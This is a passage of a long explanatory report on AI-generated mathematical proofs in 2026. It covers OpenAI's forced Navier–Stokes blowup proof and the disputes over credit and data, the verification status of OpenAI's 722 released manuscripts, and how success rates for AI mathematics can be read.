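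Lei and Ren prove that even an arbitrarily small force can lead to a blowup if the fluid is already moving smoothly at the start. This weakens the objection that the force alone is responsible for the blowup, though a blowup with no force would still be a different theorem.

The best evidence that people can understand this proof also comes from Lei and Ren, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai. In September Gusev and Bernal Neira noted that outside mathematicians had not finished reviewing OpenAI's 166-page report. Lei and Ren then rewrote the argument in two papers, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and *Part II*, in which they claimed "no original mathematical contribution". In less than twelve weeks they understood the proof well enough to simplify it. Their simplified proof of 27 November keeps two of OpenAI's main ideas but removes three stages of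 the original construction and replaces an infinite series of corrections to the vortex with a finite procedure.

### Where the approach came from

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked for several years on using a force to make fluid equations blow up. Their forces were "rough", meaning they had only a few well-behaved rates of change, whereas a smooth force has infinitely many. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes one of their constructions for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. For that construction, they could guarantee only one well-behaved rate of change for the force. With the mathematician Zheng, they extended the method to fluids with a very weak form of viscosity.

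Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, of Anthropic, set out to make the force smooth. They worked together for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Both describe the work as a personal project without their employers' involvement. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained blowups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, a related system. They checked the proofs in Lean a week later. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster found the AI's written explanation barely readable, so the two began working through it step by step to write papers others could follow.

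Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea. Terence Tao read the new papers before their release and called them "a remarkable achievement". eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a chronological collection of public posts about the affair, also reports Tao's view that nothing in principle seemed to prevent the method from reaching the Navier–Stokes equations. An expert could therefore see where the approach might lead, but nobody had yet shown how to handle full viscosity, which tends to smooth a flow before it can break down.

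### OpenAI's run

On 1 September OpenAI's staff heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. A new internal model was doing unusually well on mathematical tests, so they ran it on all six remaining problems and a few easier ones. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

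OpenAI's blog post describes the run. Staff divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of each problem. Some groups got A and B, and others got C and D. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. One of the easier problems was whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without a force. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff and persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. When a version of the model with more training became available, they switched the agents to it.

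The staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The group that found the proof, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, had received ideas this way. It finished on Saturday 5 September, at the end of the 88 hours that the press reported. GPT-6 Astra spent the next 17 hours on the Lean proof.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI presumably paid less than its customers would. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that the computing cost OpenAI about $1 million, but the company told reporters that the problem had cost millions.

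Before the announcement, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wrote to Alpöge that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster said this was untrue. During calls with OpenAI, he learned that a team had worked on the problem, trying many approaches and starting with easier problems. He also learned that Codex had helped write the prompt OpenAI showed him. OpenAI's blog post confirms most of this.

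Bubeck's phrase is easier to defend if it refers only to the mathematics. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningful mathematical ideas. This is plausible, and Buckmaster's complaint was about the team's management of the search and the enormous computing power, not about lemmas secretly supplied by people. Quanta Magazine described the agents as "autonomous" and "under their direction" in the same sentence, which is about right, since the staff decided where to look and the agents found the proof.

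### What OpenAI knew about the earlier work

OpenAI acknowledges that it later realised the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Elliot Glazer, who leads mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to find their source. In posts reproduced by eChai Ventures, he wrote that he had heard the story from OpenAI employees, none of whom could trace it to anyone outside the company. A prediction on X that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes then attracted 3.4 million views. It was wrong, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved the version of the Euler problem that includes a force.

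Even a false rumour can help a competitor by suggesting that a famous problem is within reach. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw may be enough for someone else's agents to find it. Without the rumour, OpenAI might never have spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes that week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that it tried because of the rumours.

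Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had heard more than this. When Bubeck told the pair that the model had proved versions C and D, Buckmaster took it as a warning sign, because he knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the problem with a smooth force. Scientific American reports his allegation that a team at OpenAI was already working on the problem and turned to forcing after learning about the pair's work.

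There are more innocent explanations. Two of the four official versions allow a force, and OpenAI says it assigned all four. The agents could also have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers in their stored copy of the internet. Glazer later heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", which would have pointed towards versions A and B. The pair were in contact with OpenAI before the run ended, but in his email of 3 September to one of its mathematicians, Buckmaster named neither the problem nor the method. None of this rules out a more detailed leak. The agents' logs might show when and why they turned to a force, but OpenAI has them.

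The two sides also describe the resemblance between the proofs differently. OpenAI wrote that the proofs "differ significantly". Howlett reported that the company's Euler proof used a totally different method from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. Alpöge started reading OpenAI's proof on the evening of its release and thought it looked more like another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than like the one they had just published. This was a first impression in a joking post, so it is weak evidence, but it gives more reason to ask about their private drafts.

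### The question about training data

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On the calls, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer.

An agent could have opened the drafts during the run, or the drafts could have been in the model's training data. OpenAI denied the first possibility, writing that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It called the second unlikely but wrote that it "cannot rule out" that its models benefited somewhat from the pair's usage data, stripped of identifying details. Alpöge half-jokingly praised the company for "straight coming clean".

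Buckmaster then pointed out that the new model's training began on 28 August, nearly two weeks after the Euler breakthrough. The drafts could therefore have been in the training data, but the dates don't show that they were. Even if they were, a model doesn't necessarily learn a usable method from a few documents among trillions of words. In his original statement, Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

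OpenAI's denial has since become firmer. By late September, Gusev and Bernal Neira had reported that, according to the company, its investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. That is more reassuring than "cannot rule out", but OpenAI was investigating itself and no outsider has confirmed the finding. TNW lists the facts that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and what the agents' logs contain.

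The dispute also matters to other mathematicians. Axios described it as a "core trust question" about whether researchers can safely use a developer's tools for unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians who doubt this can avoid the tools or read the data settings closely, but the tools are now so good that avoiding them means giving up a lot of useful help.

### The authorship offer

OpenAI approached the pair on 6 September, after the Lean check, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. Bubeck messaged Alpöge, promising the pair "all the academic accolades" and offering to share everything, including the prompts. Buckmaster then had two calls with Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician that afternoon, without Alpöge.

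Buckmaster says that OpenAI made two offers. Under the first, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found it. He says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". Buckmaster declined both offers and took a remark about his career as a threat.

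Bubeck gives a different account in TNW. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's own proof when he said "it would be simpler if Levent [Alpöge] was not an Anthropic employee". He thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck also says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He apologised for the career remark. He says he made it in response to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and withdrew it at once. Altman supported him and said OpenAI had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize.

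The two accounts are closer than the angry posts suggest. In both, OpenAI wanted Buckmaster's name but not Alpöge's on a paper about a proof that OpenAI's agents had found. They differ on how firmly Bubeck insisted and what he meant by the career remark, and nobody independent has examined the evidence. The offer of all the accolades was generous, but it would have divided the credit inaccurately, since the pair had not proved the theorem.

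OpenAI did acknowledge that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first. eChai Ventures notes that the company's first post announcing the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned neither the pair nor Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, though a follow-up three minutes later congratulated the pair. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University had made a similar complaint in August, saying that one of OpenAI's ten results, on sphere packing, had relied on his 2016 paper. He accused the company of "running roughshod" over earlier work. OpenAI replied that it would make updates in line with academic practice.

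### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, that the problem had "apparently been settled", and called the process for evaluating solutions and assigning credit "deliberately unhurried". It had still not announced a prize when it published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December. The institute acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but it stood by their principles, which it described as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Lei and Ren's papers should help the result gain that acceptance.

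The rules also let the institute recognise earlier researchers by naming their work in the prize citation or recommending that they be included in the award, according to a clause quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). The same user imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. That is speculation, but the institute could at least mention them in the citation. A decision may take years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved, in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

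### What people contribute to other AI proofs

People can influence an AI proof at several stages, from choosing the problem to rewriting the finished argument. An unusually hands-off case came from Anthropic in August 2026, three months before the full Riemann proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that an employee who had never studied mathematics in depth told a Claude model that was still internal to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and made none of the mathematical decisions. The model proved that more than 66% of the zeros the hypothesis concerns lie on the line where Riemann expected all of them, up from a previous record of about 42%, but it did not prove the hypothesis itself. It produced more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument and looked for gaps.

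Choosing the Riemann hypothesis took little insight, since it is on every list of great problems. OpenAI's decision to drop the other Millennium problems and concentrate on Navier–Stokes was more valuable, because it took judgement to see what the Euler solution implied, even if the staff could not have written either proof.

Sometimes a person has to correct the question before an AI can give a meaningful answer. Erdős's problem 728 had trivial answers until users of Bloom's website corrected the wording, so they deserve part of the credit for a meaningful solution. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems needed no such correction because experts had already stated them carefully.

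Expert guidance is the hardest contribution to measure. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach to the full Riemann proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The quote doesn't show which ideas were Alpöge's.

According to Radar Digital, Carlo Pagano guided Google DeepMind's agents in their work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often each possible class group occurs. A class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but if one also allows √−5, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Pagano's guidance could have meant proposing the central idea or telling the agents which of their own ideas to pursue, and the prompts would show which it was.

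People used to have to pick the one good attempt out of many bad ones, which could be a substantial share of the work. Software now does much of this sorting. Lean automatically rejects faulty formal proofs, Codex picked out useful partial ideas during the Navier–Stokes run, and Claude sorted through its own 600 ideas about the zeta function. A person who only waits for Lean to accept a proof contributes very little to the mathematics.

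Rewriting can improve the theorem as well as the prose. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Standard methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent 2 even slightly. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted the assumption with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. They also refuted the corresponding assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, but the assumption had ruled out any saving of this kind.

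Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that the two authors had simplified and strengthened it. The model deserves the credit for the breakthrough, but the published result is better than the model's own. A reader who took the paper as the model's unaided work would overrate the model's writing and perhaps its mathematics.

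### Grading the AI's share

The Google DeepMind scale from Feng and colleagues grades a result's significance and the AI's autonomy separately. It can be tried on two of these proofs.

The Navier–Stokes proof belongs in the top grade for significance because it settled a Millennium problem, even if many specialists would have preferred a blowup without a force. Its autonomy grade depends on what counts as a contribution. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together, which suggests collaboration. But nobody has identified a mathematical idea that OpenAI's staff supplied, and Codex did some of the coordination. "Essentially autonomous", the highest of the three autonomy grades, seems the better grade for the mathematics, as long as readers know that people managed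 the search. This grade rests mainly on OpenAI's account, so evidence from the agents' logs could change it.

The Riemann proof is also a landmark, and "collaboration", the middle grade, fits it better because Alpöge guided the approach. But this grade is broad enough to cover both a mathematician who gave only one decisive hint and one who worked with the model every day. The scale would be more informative with a short list of the ideas that humans contributed.

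Neither grade covers earlier researchers. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa took no part in OpenAI's run, so their years of work on forced blowups do not lower its autonomy grade. This makes sense for measuring a model, since human mathematicians also build on other people's papers. But a reader could easily take "essentially autonomous" to mean that the agents started from nothing, when it describes how they worked in those 88 hours.

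## What was in OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, and how much of it has been checked?

Lei and Ren took most of twelve weeks to understand and simplify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They were still working on it on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, some close to 200 pages long. Mathematicians have since confirmed a few of the results, and OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers. Many of the rest have not yet been read carefully.

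### What the release contains

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts by problem into 372 result families, which average about two manuscripts each, though some have many more. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the most prominent families, one of which contains nine closely related papers on whether a moving fluid can carry out any computation. The number of families is therefore a better guide than the number of manuscripts to how many problems the model made progress on. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

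OpenAI says that 63% of the 372 families (about 234) fully solve their problem and another 27% (about 100) solve special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The remaining 37 or so make other kinds of progress. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument, which usually takes longer to check than a single example.

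Solving a special case of a major problem can matter more than fully solving a minor one. Two families cover special cases of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Hodge conjecture, both Millennium Prize problems, while some of the fully solved problems are much less well known. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40. They count 90 results on a list of the 500 top open problems in mathematics, but AI models drew up that ranking.

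Some of the titles suggest more than the theorems prove. One paper proves that computers can multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in roughly n^2.25 steps, whereas the schoolbook method takes about n³. The proof shows only that suitable methods exist, and Xie notes that it doesn't give a table size at which one would be competitive. Another paper states that a certain arrangement in quantum theory can have exactly three parts in dimension six. That result relies on an ordinary floating-point computation, so it holds only if the software handled the arithmetic as the programming language's designers intended.

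### A strip without zeros

The most famous result in the release concerns the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the strip's centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge that narrows further up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none have a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

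The theorem limits how irregularly the primes can be spaced. A standard formula predicts how many primes there are below a number x, and the prediction can now be off by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^80, that limit is about 10^70. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower it to about 10^40.

The 199-page proof works with the Möbius function, which equals 1 for a product of an even number of different primes, −1 for an odd number, and 0 if any prime appears twice. For example, it equals 1 for 6, −1 for 30 and 0 for 12. If the 1s and −1s almost cancel in long sums, the zeta function can't have zeros far to the right. According to Xie, the model placed the sum of Möbius values in a large family of related sums. It then used a theory from 1977 to turn that family into a different one, in which mathematicians already knew that the terms cancel on average.

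This result had a Lean proof within days of the release. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so it is unlikely to mistranslate the theorem. They add that an outsider had repeated the check. The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, the larger family that appears in Alpöge's release, but Xie inspected only the part about zeta.

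Alpöge's proof of 20 November gave a stronger result for both zeta and the Dirichlet L-functions, so the strip was a record for 45 days. Anything that follows from the October theorem for these functions now also follows from Alpöge's.

The strip is also not representative of a typical run. OpenAI said that it didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computing power. They very roughly estimate that the three hours of ChatGPT Pro used for the average result cost $100 to $1,000.

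### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that would decide, for any polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists, but they did not know whether one exists for solutions in fractions. An equation can have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers. For example, the only solution to 2x = 1 is ½.

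The natural approach was to find equations that pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. Such equations would turn a method for fractions into one for whole numbers, which cannot exist. But nobody found suitable equations, and OpenAI's 62-page argument does not use them.

The proof supposes that some method can always decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions. To decide whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, one then alternates between two searches. In the first, a computer tries whole numbers, and will eventually find a solution if there is one. The second uses the supposed method to answer a growing series of questions about fractions. The main work of the paper is to prove that if the equation has no whole-number solution, one of these answers will eventually show it. One of the searches must therefore finish, so together they would decide every equation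 in whole numbers. Since that is impossible, the method for fractions can't exist.

This result is much less well supported than the one about the strip. Xie lists no Lean proof for it as of 11 October. It also relies on two other new papers from the release, one about elliptic curves (equations such as y² = x³ − 2) and one that connects certain symmetries in number theory with functions called modular forms. Leech and colleagues describe both as unconfirmed. The family that contains the second paper relies on an unrefereed preprint by Thorne from August 2026. Refereeing all 62 pages of this paper would check only the last stage of the argument, and a serious error in either supporting paper could reopen the question.

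### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It is about puzzles in which a player colours the points of a network. Each link between two points has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, the player can easily find one by picking a colour for one point, following the links to work out the others, and starting again with a different colour if the rules clash.

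This method fails if even a few rules conflict. According to the conjecture, when there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from puzzles where no colouring satisfies even 1%. The same goes for percentages still closer to 100 and 0. NP-hard means that a fast method for this task would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that no one has yet found a fast way to solve.

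Computer scientists care about these puzzles because they had already shown that the conjecture would settle many practical questions. One concerns dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, so there is little point in looking for a fast method that does.

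OpenAI's model proved the conjecture. The proof's main new device is to hide each colour inside a much larger set of symbols and then add random noise. The noise rarely changes an honest answer but exposes a broad class of dishonest ones. An earlier theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra then applies unchanged. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new.

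The Lean proof has 475 files and includes proofs of the major earlier theorems it needs. Xie judged that the statement it proves is the full conjecture and that the proof depends on no other paper in the release. A mistake elsewhere in the 722 manuscripts would therefore not invalidate it, but could invalidate the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem.

### How much has a Lean proof

Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. That is about 300 of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. The percentage can't be applied to the 372 families, because a family may have Lean code for one paper and none for the others.

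| Count | Unit | Figure in early October |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions, by OpenAI's account | Result families | 63%, about 234 of 372 |
| Special cases, by OpenAI's account | Result families | 27%, about 100 of 372 |
| Lean proof of the main result | Manuscripts | 42%, about 300 of 719 |
| Lean proof of the headline result, in Xie's survey | Prominent families | 19 of 38 |
| Withdrawn | Manuscripts | 3 of 722 |
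| Repaired | Proofs | 14 |

Of the 38 families in Xie's survey, another five had Lean proofs only for supporting lemmas or companion results, and the remaining 14 had no formal proof.

These numbers have probably risen since, and Xie's table was out of date almost immediately. It first recorded only a companion result for a famous Erdős conjecture. The conjecture is that if the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced runs of every length. When Xie returned to the repository to correct the draft, the repository also linked to a Lean proof of the conjecture itself.

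Checks of the formal statements have lagged behind. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that these statements matched the original problems. In Xie's survey, an AI model compared the papers with the Lean files for each family, and 17 of the 19 headline statements appeared to match the ordinary ones. The comparison covered only the symmetric case of Mahler's conjecture, which is about the volumes of convex shapes, and Xie records no verdict on the statement for the zero-free strip. The survey is useful for deciding where to look first, but it is weak evidence of correctness because an AI made the comparison and Xie did not compile any of the Lean code. A specialist should still read each statement, since Kevin Buzzard found that the Lean file for Lech's conjecture covers only a corollary.

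In OpenAI's own catalogue of the formalizations, the entry for review status was "unchecked".

### One sign error and three papers

On 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. Those two papers therefore lost their support, even if their other steps were correct.

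The withdrawn papers were about Weil classes, which mathematicians use as test cases for the Hodge conjecture. Xie found that the release's separate paper on a different case of that conjecture, where the error could otherwise have spread, never cites them. In Xie's table, only two of the 38 headline results clearly depend on other papers by OpenAI: Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions and the special case of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. An error in the papers they depend on would be very embarrassing because both results are so prominent.

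By 10 October the company had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues call this normal for research at the frontier of mathematics, which is plausible, but they give no error rate for ordinary preprints. The withdrawn and repaired papers together make up about 2.4% of the release. The true share of papers with errors is almost certainly higher, because this figure includes only errors found within four days, and nobody had opened some of the papers. The same may be true of preprints by human authors, which rarely get hundreds of readers in their first week.

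*Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) notes that even the best journals have printed papers that are "simply wrong". One of OpenAI's manuscripts, which has a Lean proof in the repository, states in a remark that a corollary published in 2017 is false.

The remaining errors are most likely in long calculations without Lean code. A paper on the Kervaire invariant, which arises in the study of high-dimensional spheres, is a good candidate. Xie reports that its conclusion depends on about 1,700 lines of hand calculation. Several statements leave a numerical factor unspecified, although a later step depends on signs. The paper has a section on reproducibility but supplies no code. None of this shows the result is wrong, but a referee would want to begin there.

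### What specialists made of it

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said of one of the proofs, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." His comment opens The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a blog post from Proofs and Prompts, collected other mathematicians' first thoughts. Tim Santens had considered a result like the zero-free strip "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory in the section on that field.

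These reactions are good evidence that the problems matter, which a specialist can judge from the statement of a theorem, but not that the proofs are right. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, said he had not examined any of the papers in detail and expected the checking to take months. A quick look suggested to him that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality".

Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two problems "deeply creative". He considered the problems as far apart as possible, but he found his favourite trick in the solutions, which is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He also found the paper in which he and Sabine Braun had used the trick, and Hannah Alpert's later paper extending theirs.

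Xie's survey suggests that this is typical of the release. The most common pattern was an established method applied in a new setting. For example, the proof that Thompson's group F is not amenable, which addresses a famous question about infinite groups, uses a 1983 theorem about maps without even approximate fixed points. Xie graded the main ideas in each family as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear, often with a mixture of labels. Only the family about computation in fluids was graded "incremental" overall. These grades are provisional because an AI model made the first assessments and, for some families, did not run a fresh literature search.

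The zero-free strip result may be important without being very original. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari, who called it "a very strong intermediate result" and wrote that no one had imagined proving it without also getting the full hypothesis. They also quote the verdict "nothing much" on its originality, and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Both judgements can be right, because making two known methods work together may be a modest idea, but it achieved what nobody else had managed.

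Someone else had already proved at least one of the results. Naimark's problem, a question about algebras of operators, was still partly open in the summer of 2026 because the known counterexample needed an assumption beyond the usual foundations of mathematics. OpenAI's model removed that assumption, but Tanaka had done so two weeks earlier, in a preprint of 22 September that also proved slightly more. The OpenAI paper acknowledges this.

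Other papers credit earlier work less fully. One proves that a standard model of fast-moving charged particles never breaks down, using a method close to earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. Xie found that OpenAI's summary of the AI model's reasoning cites them six times, but the paper never mentions them. Most papers came without such a summary, so readers can't check them in this way. Xie also lists several other closely related earlier works that the manuscripts don't cite. OpenAI has said it will improve the citations and exposition in future releases.

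The Lean code can be hard to learn from too. The release includes a proof that L = BPL, meaning that random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory. According to Xie, that proof's Lean files used obfuscated names for definitions and lemmas. This doesn't affect the kernel's check of the proof, but it makes the argument harder for a person to follow.

By November, He reported general agreement that the results ranged from Fields Medal level to plainly wrong. He did not name the wrong ones, so it is unclear whether he meant any beyond the papers already withdrawn. He thought mathematicians were upset mainly because OpenAI had posted the papers without formalizing or checking all of them. He also recalled that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and had been sceptical about AI for years, told him "I think I have chosen a good time to retire" at lunch soon after the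 release.

Some of the manuscripts have already led to further mathematics. One proves that an explicit problem requires a very large number of logic gates when the circuit has only three layers. In a separate manuscript, Xie used a lemma from that proof to derive a lower bound on the number of gates for any fixed number of layers from three up.

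## How many problems do the models fail on for each one they solve?

OpenAI's 372 result families came from about 4,000 problems. The company published nothing on nearly ten problems for every one it published on. Most announcements of mathematical results leave out the number of attempts, which makes a list of successes very hard to interpret.

### Two models with twelve solutions each

Suppose two developers each announce that their model has solved 12 open problems. One tried its model on 24 problems and the other on 1,200, so the first model solved half of its problems and the second solved 1%. The two announcements could still be identical. A mathematician with a similar problem would have an even chance of getting a solution from the first model, but would need to give the second model 69 such problems to have an even chance of getting at least one solution.

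This comparison assumes that the two sets of problems were equally hard. If the first developer chose minor questions that nobody had tried and the second chose famous ones, the second developer's model could easily be better. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the problems. A developer can raise it without misreporting anything, by choosing easier problems.

The number of runs at each problem matters too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent run, it has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in four runs and a 65% chance in ten. An announcement that the model "solved" the problem would usually look the same whether the model had one run or ten.

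### OpenAI's own figures

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3% for October. Counting only the 63% of families that OpenAI says fully solve their problem lowers the rate to about 5.9%. Both percentages are rough, because 4,000 is a rounded figure and one family may not correspond to exactly one of the problems OpenAI gave the model.

Leech and colleagues call the October rate of 9.3% "insanely impressive" and describe the 4,000 problems as major open problems. If that description is right, the praise is fair, but neither they nor TechSpot explain how OpenAI chose the problems. The rate would still be very good if the problems came from the closing pages of recent papers, but it would be less impressive than 9.3% on the best-known questions in every field, because many of the problems may have had no serious attempts.

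Leech and colleagues also note that 9.3% is far below the 45% rate for an earlier OpenAI announcement. They take the 45% figure from a post by Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI and do not say which problems it covers. The earlier announcement is presumably the one on 21 September, when OpenAI said its model had resolved more than 100 problems. If so, a 45% rate implies that the model had tried a little over 220.

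The rate could have fallen from 45% to 9.3% without the model getting worse. OpenAI may have started with problems that looked promising and then moved on to a much larger and harder set. If the 4,000 include the earlier 220, the model had results on only about 7% of the rest. The two rates may also count different things, since the October total includes partial progress and the September one may not. It would be premature to quote the 45% as the model's success rate until OpenAI or Glazer explains what it is a share of.

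The day after the October release, *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) complained that "We know nothing about the failure rate". OpenAI had published statistics on the number of problems it attempted, so this was too strong. But Marcus was right to want more detail, because a topologist can't work out from an overall rate of 9.3% how well the model does on topology.

Much less is known about the ten results of August, which OpenAI called "a selection". *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) repeats a rumour that the company tried about 500 problems to get them, which would mean a success rate of 2%. Persiflage is the blog of the number theorist Frank Calegari, who did not know how close his source was to OpenAI but thought the number was "within the expected range". A reader replied that OpenAI was also rumoured to have many unreleased results, in which case the model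 had solved more than ten problems and the true rate was higher. The 2% is only a guess, because the number of problems tried and the number solved both depend on rumours.

### A test that counts the failures

Outsiders can avoid these uncertainties by fixing a list of problems in advance and publishing every result. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, did this in OEIS Open, the test of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database of sequences of whole numbers. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $50 and no internet access. It could use Lean and ordinary mathematical software, and it succeeded if it proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean.

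Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% of the conjectures, GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, had earlier solved 9% of the same conjectures at a similar cost per solution. All four worked on the same list, so their rates are comparable, unlike OpenAI's 9.3% and 45%. Part of the difference may be because AlphaProof Nexus used a language model released a few months before the best of the others.

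Adamczewski also tested models on a random sample of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43. Giving several of the models a library of 476,000 mathematics papers didn't help, nor did a more complicated agent that could delegate work and keep notes. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points.

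These rates are so much higher than OpenAI's mainly because the conjectures are easier. A Gemini model selected them from a collection of 2,649, with instructions to leave out famous problems and choose good candidates for automated proof. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so probably few people had tried to prove them. The test is therefore much better for comparing models than for predicting how they would do on problems that specialists have worked on for years.

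### The cost of a solution

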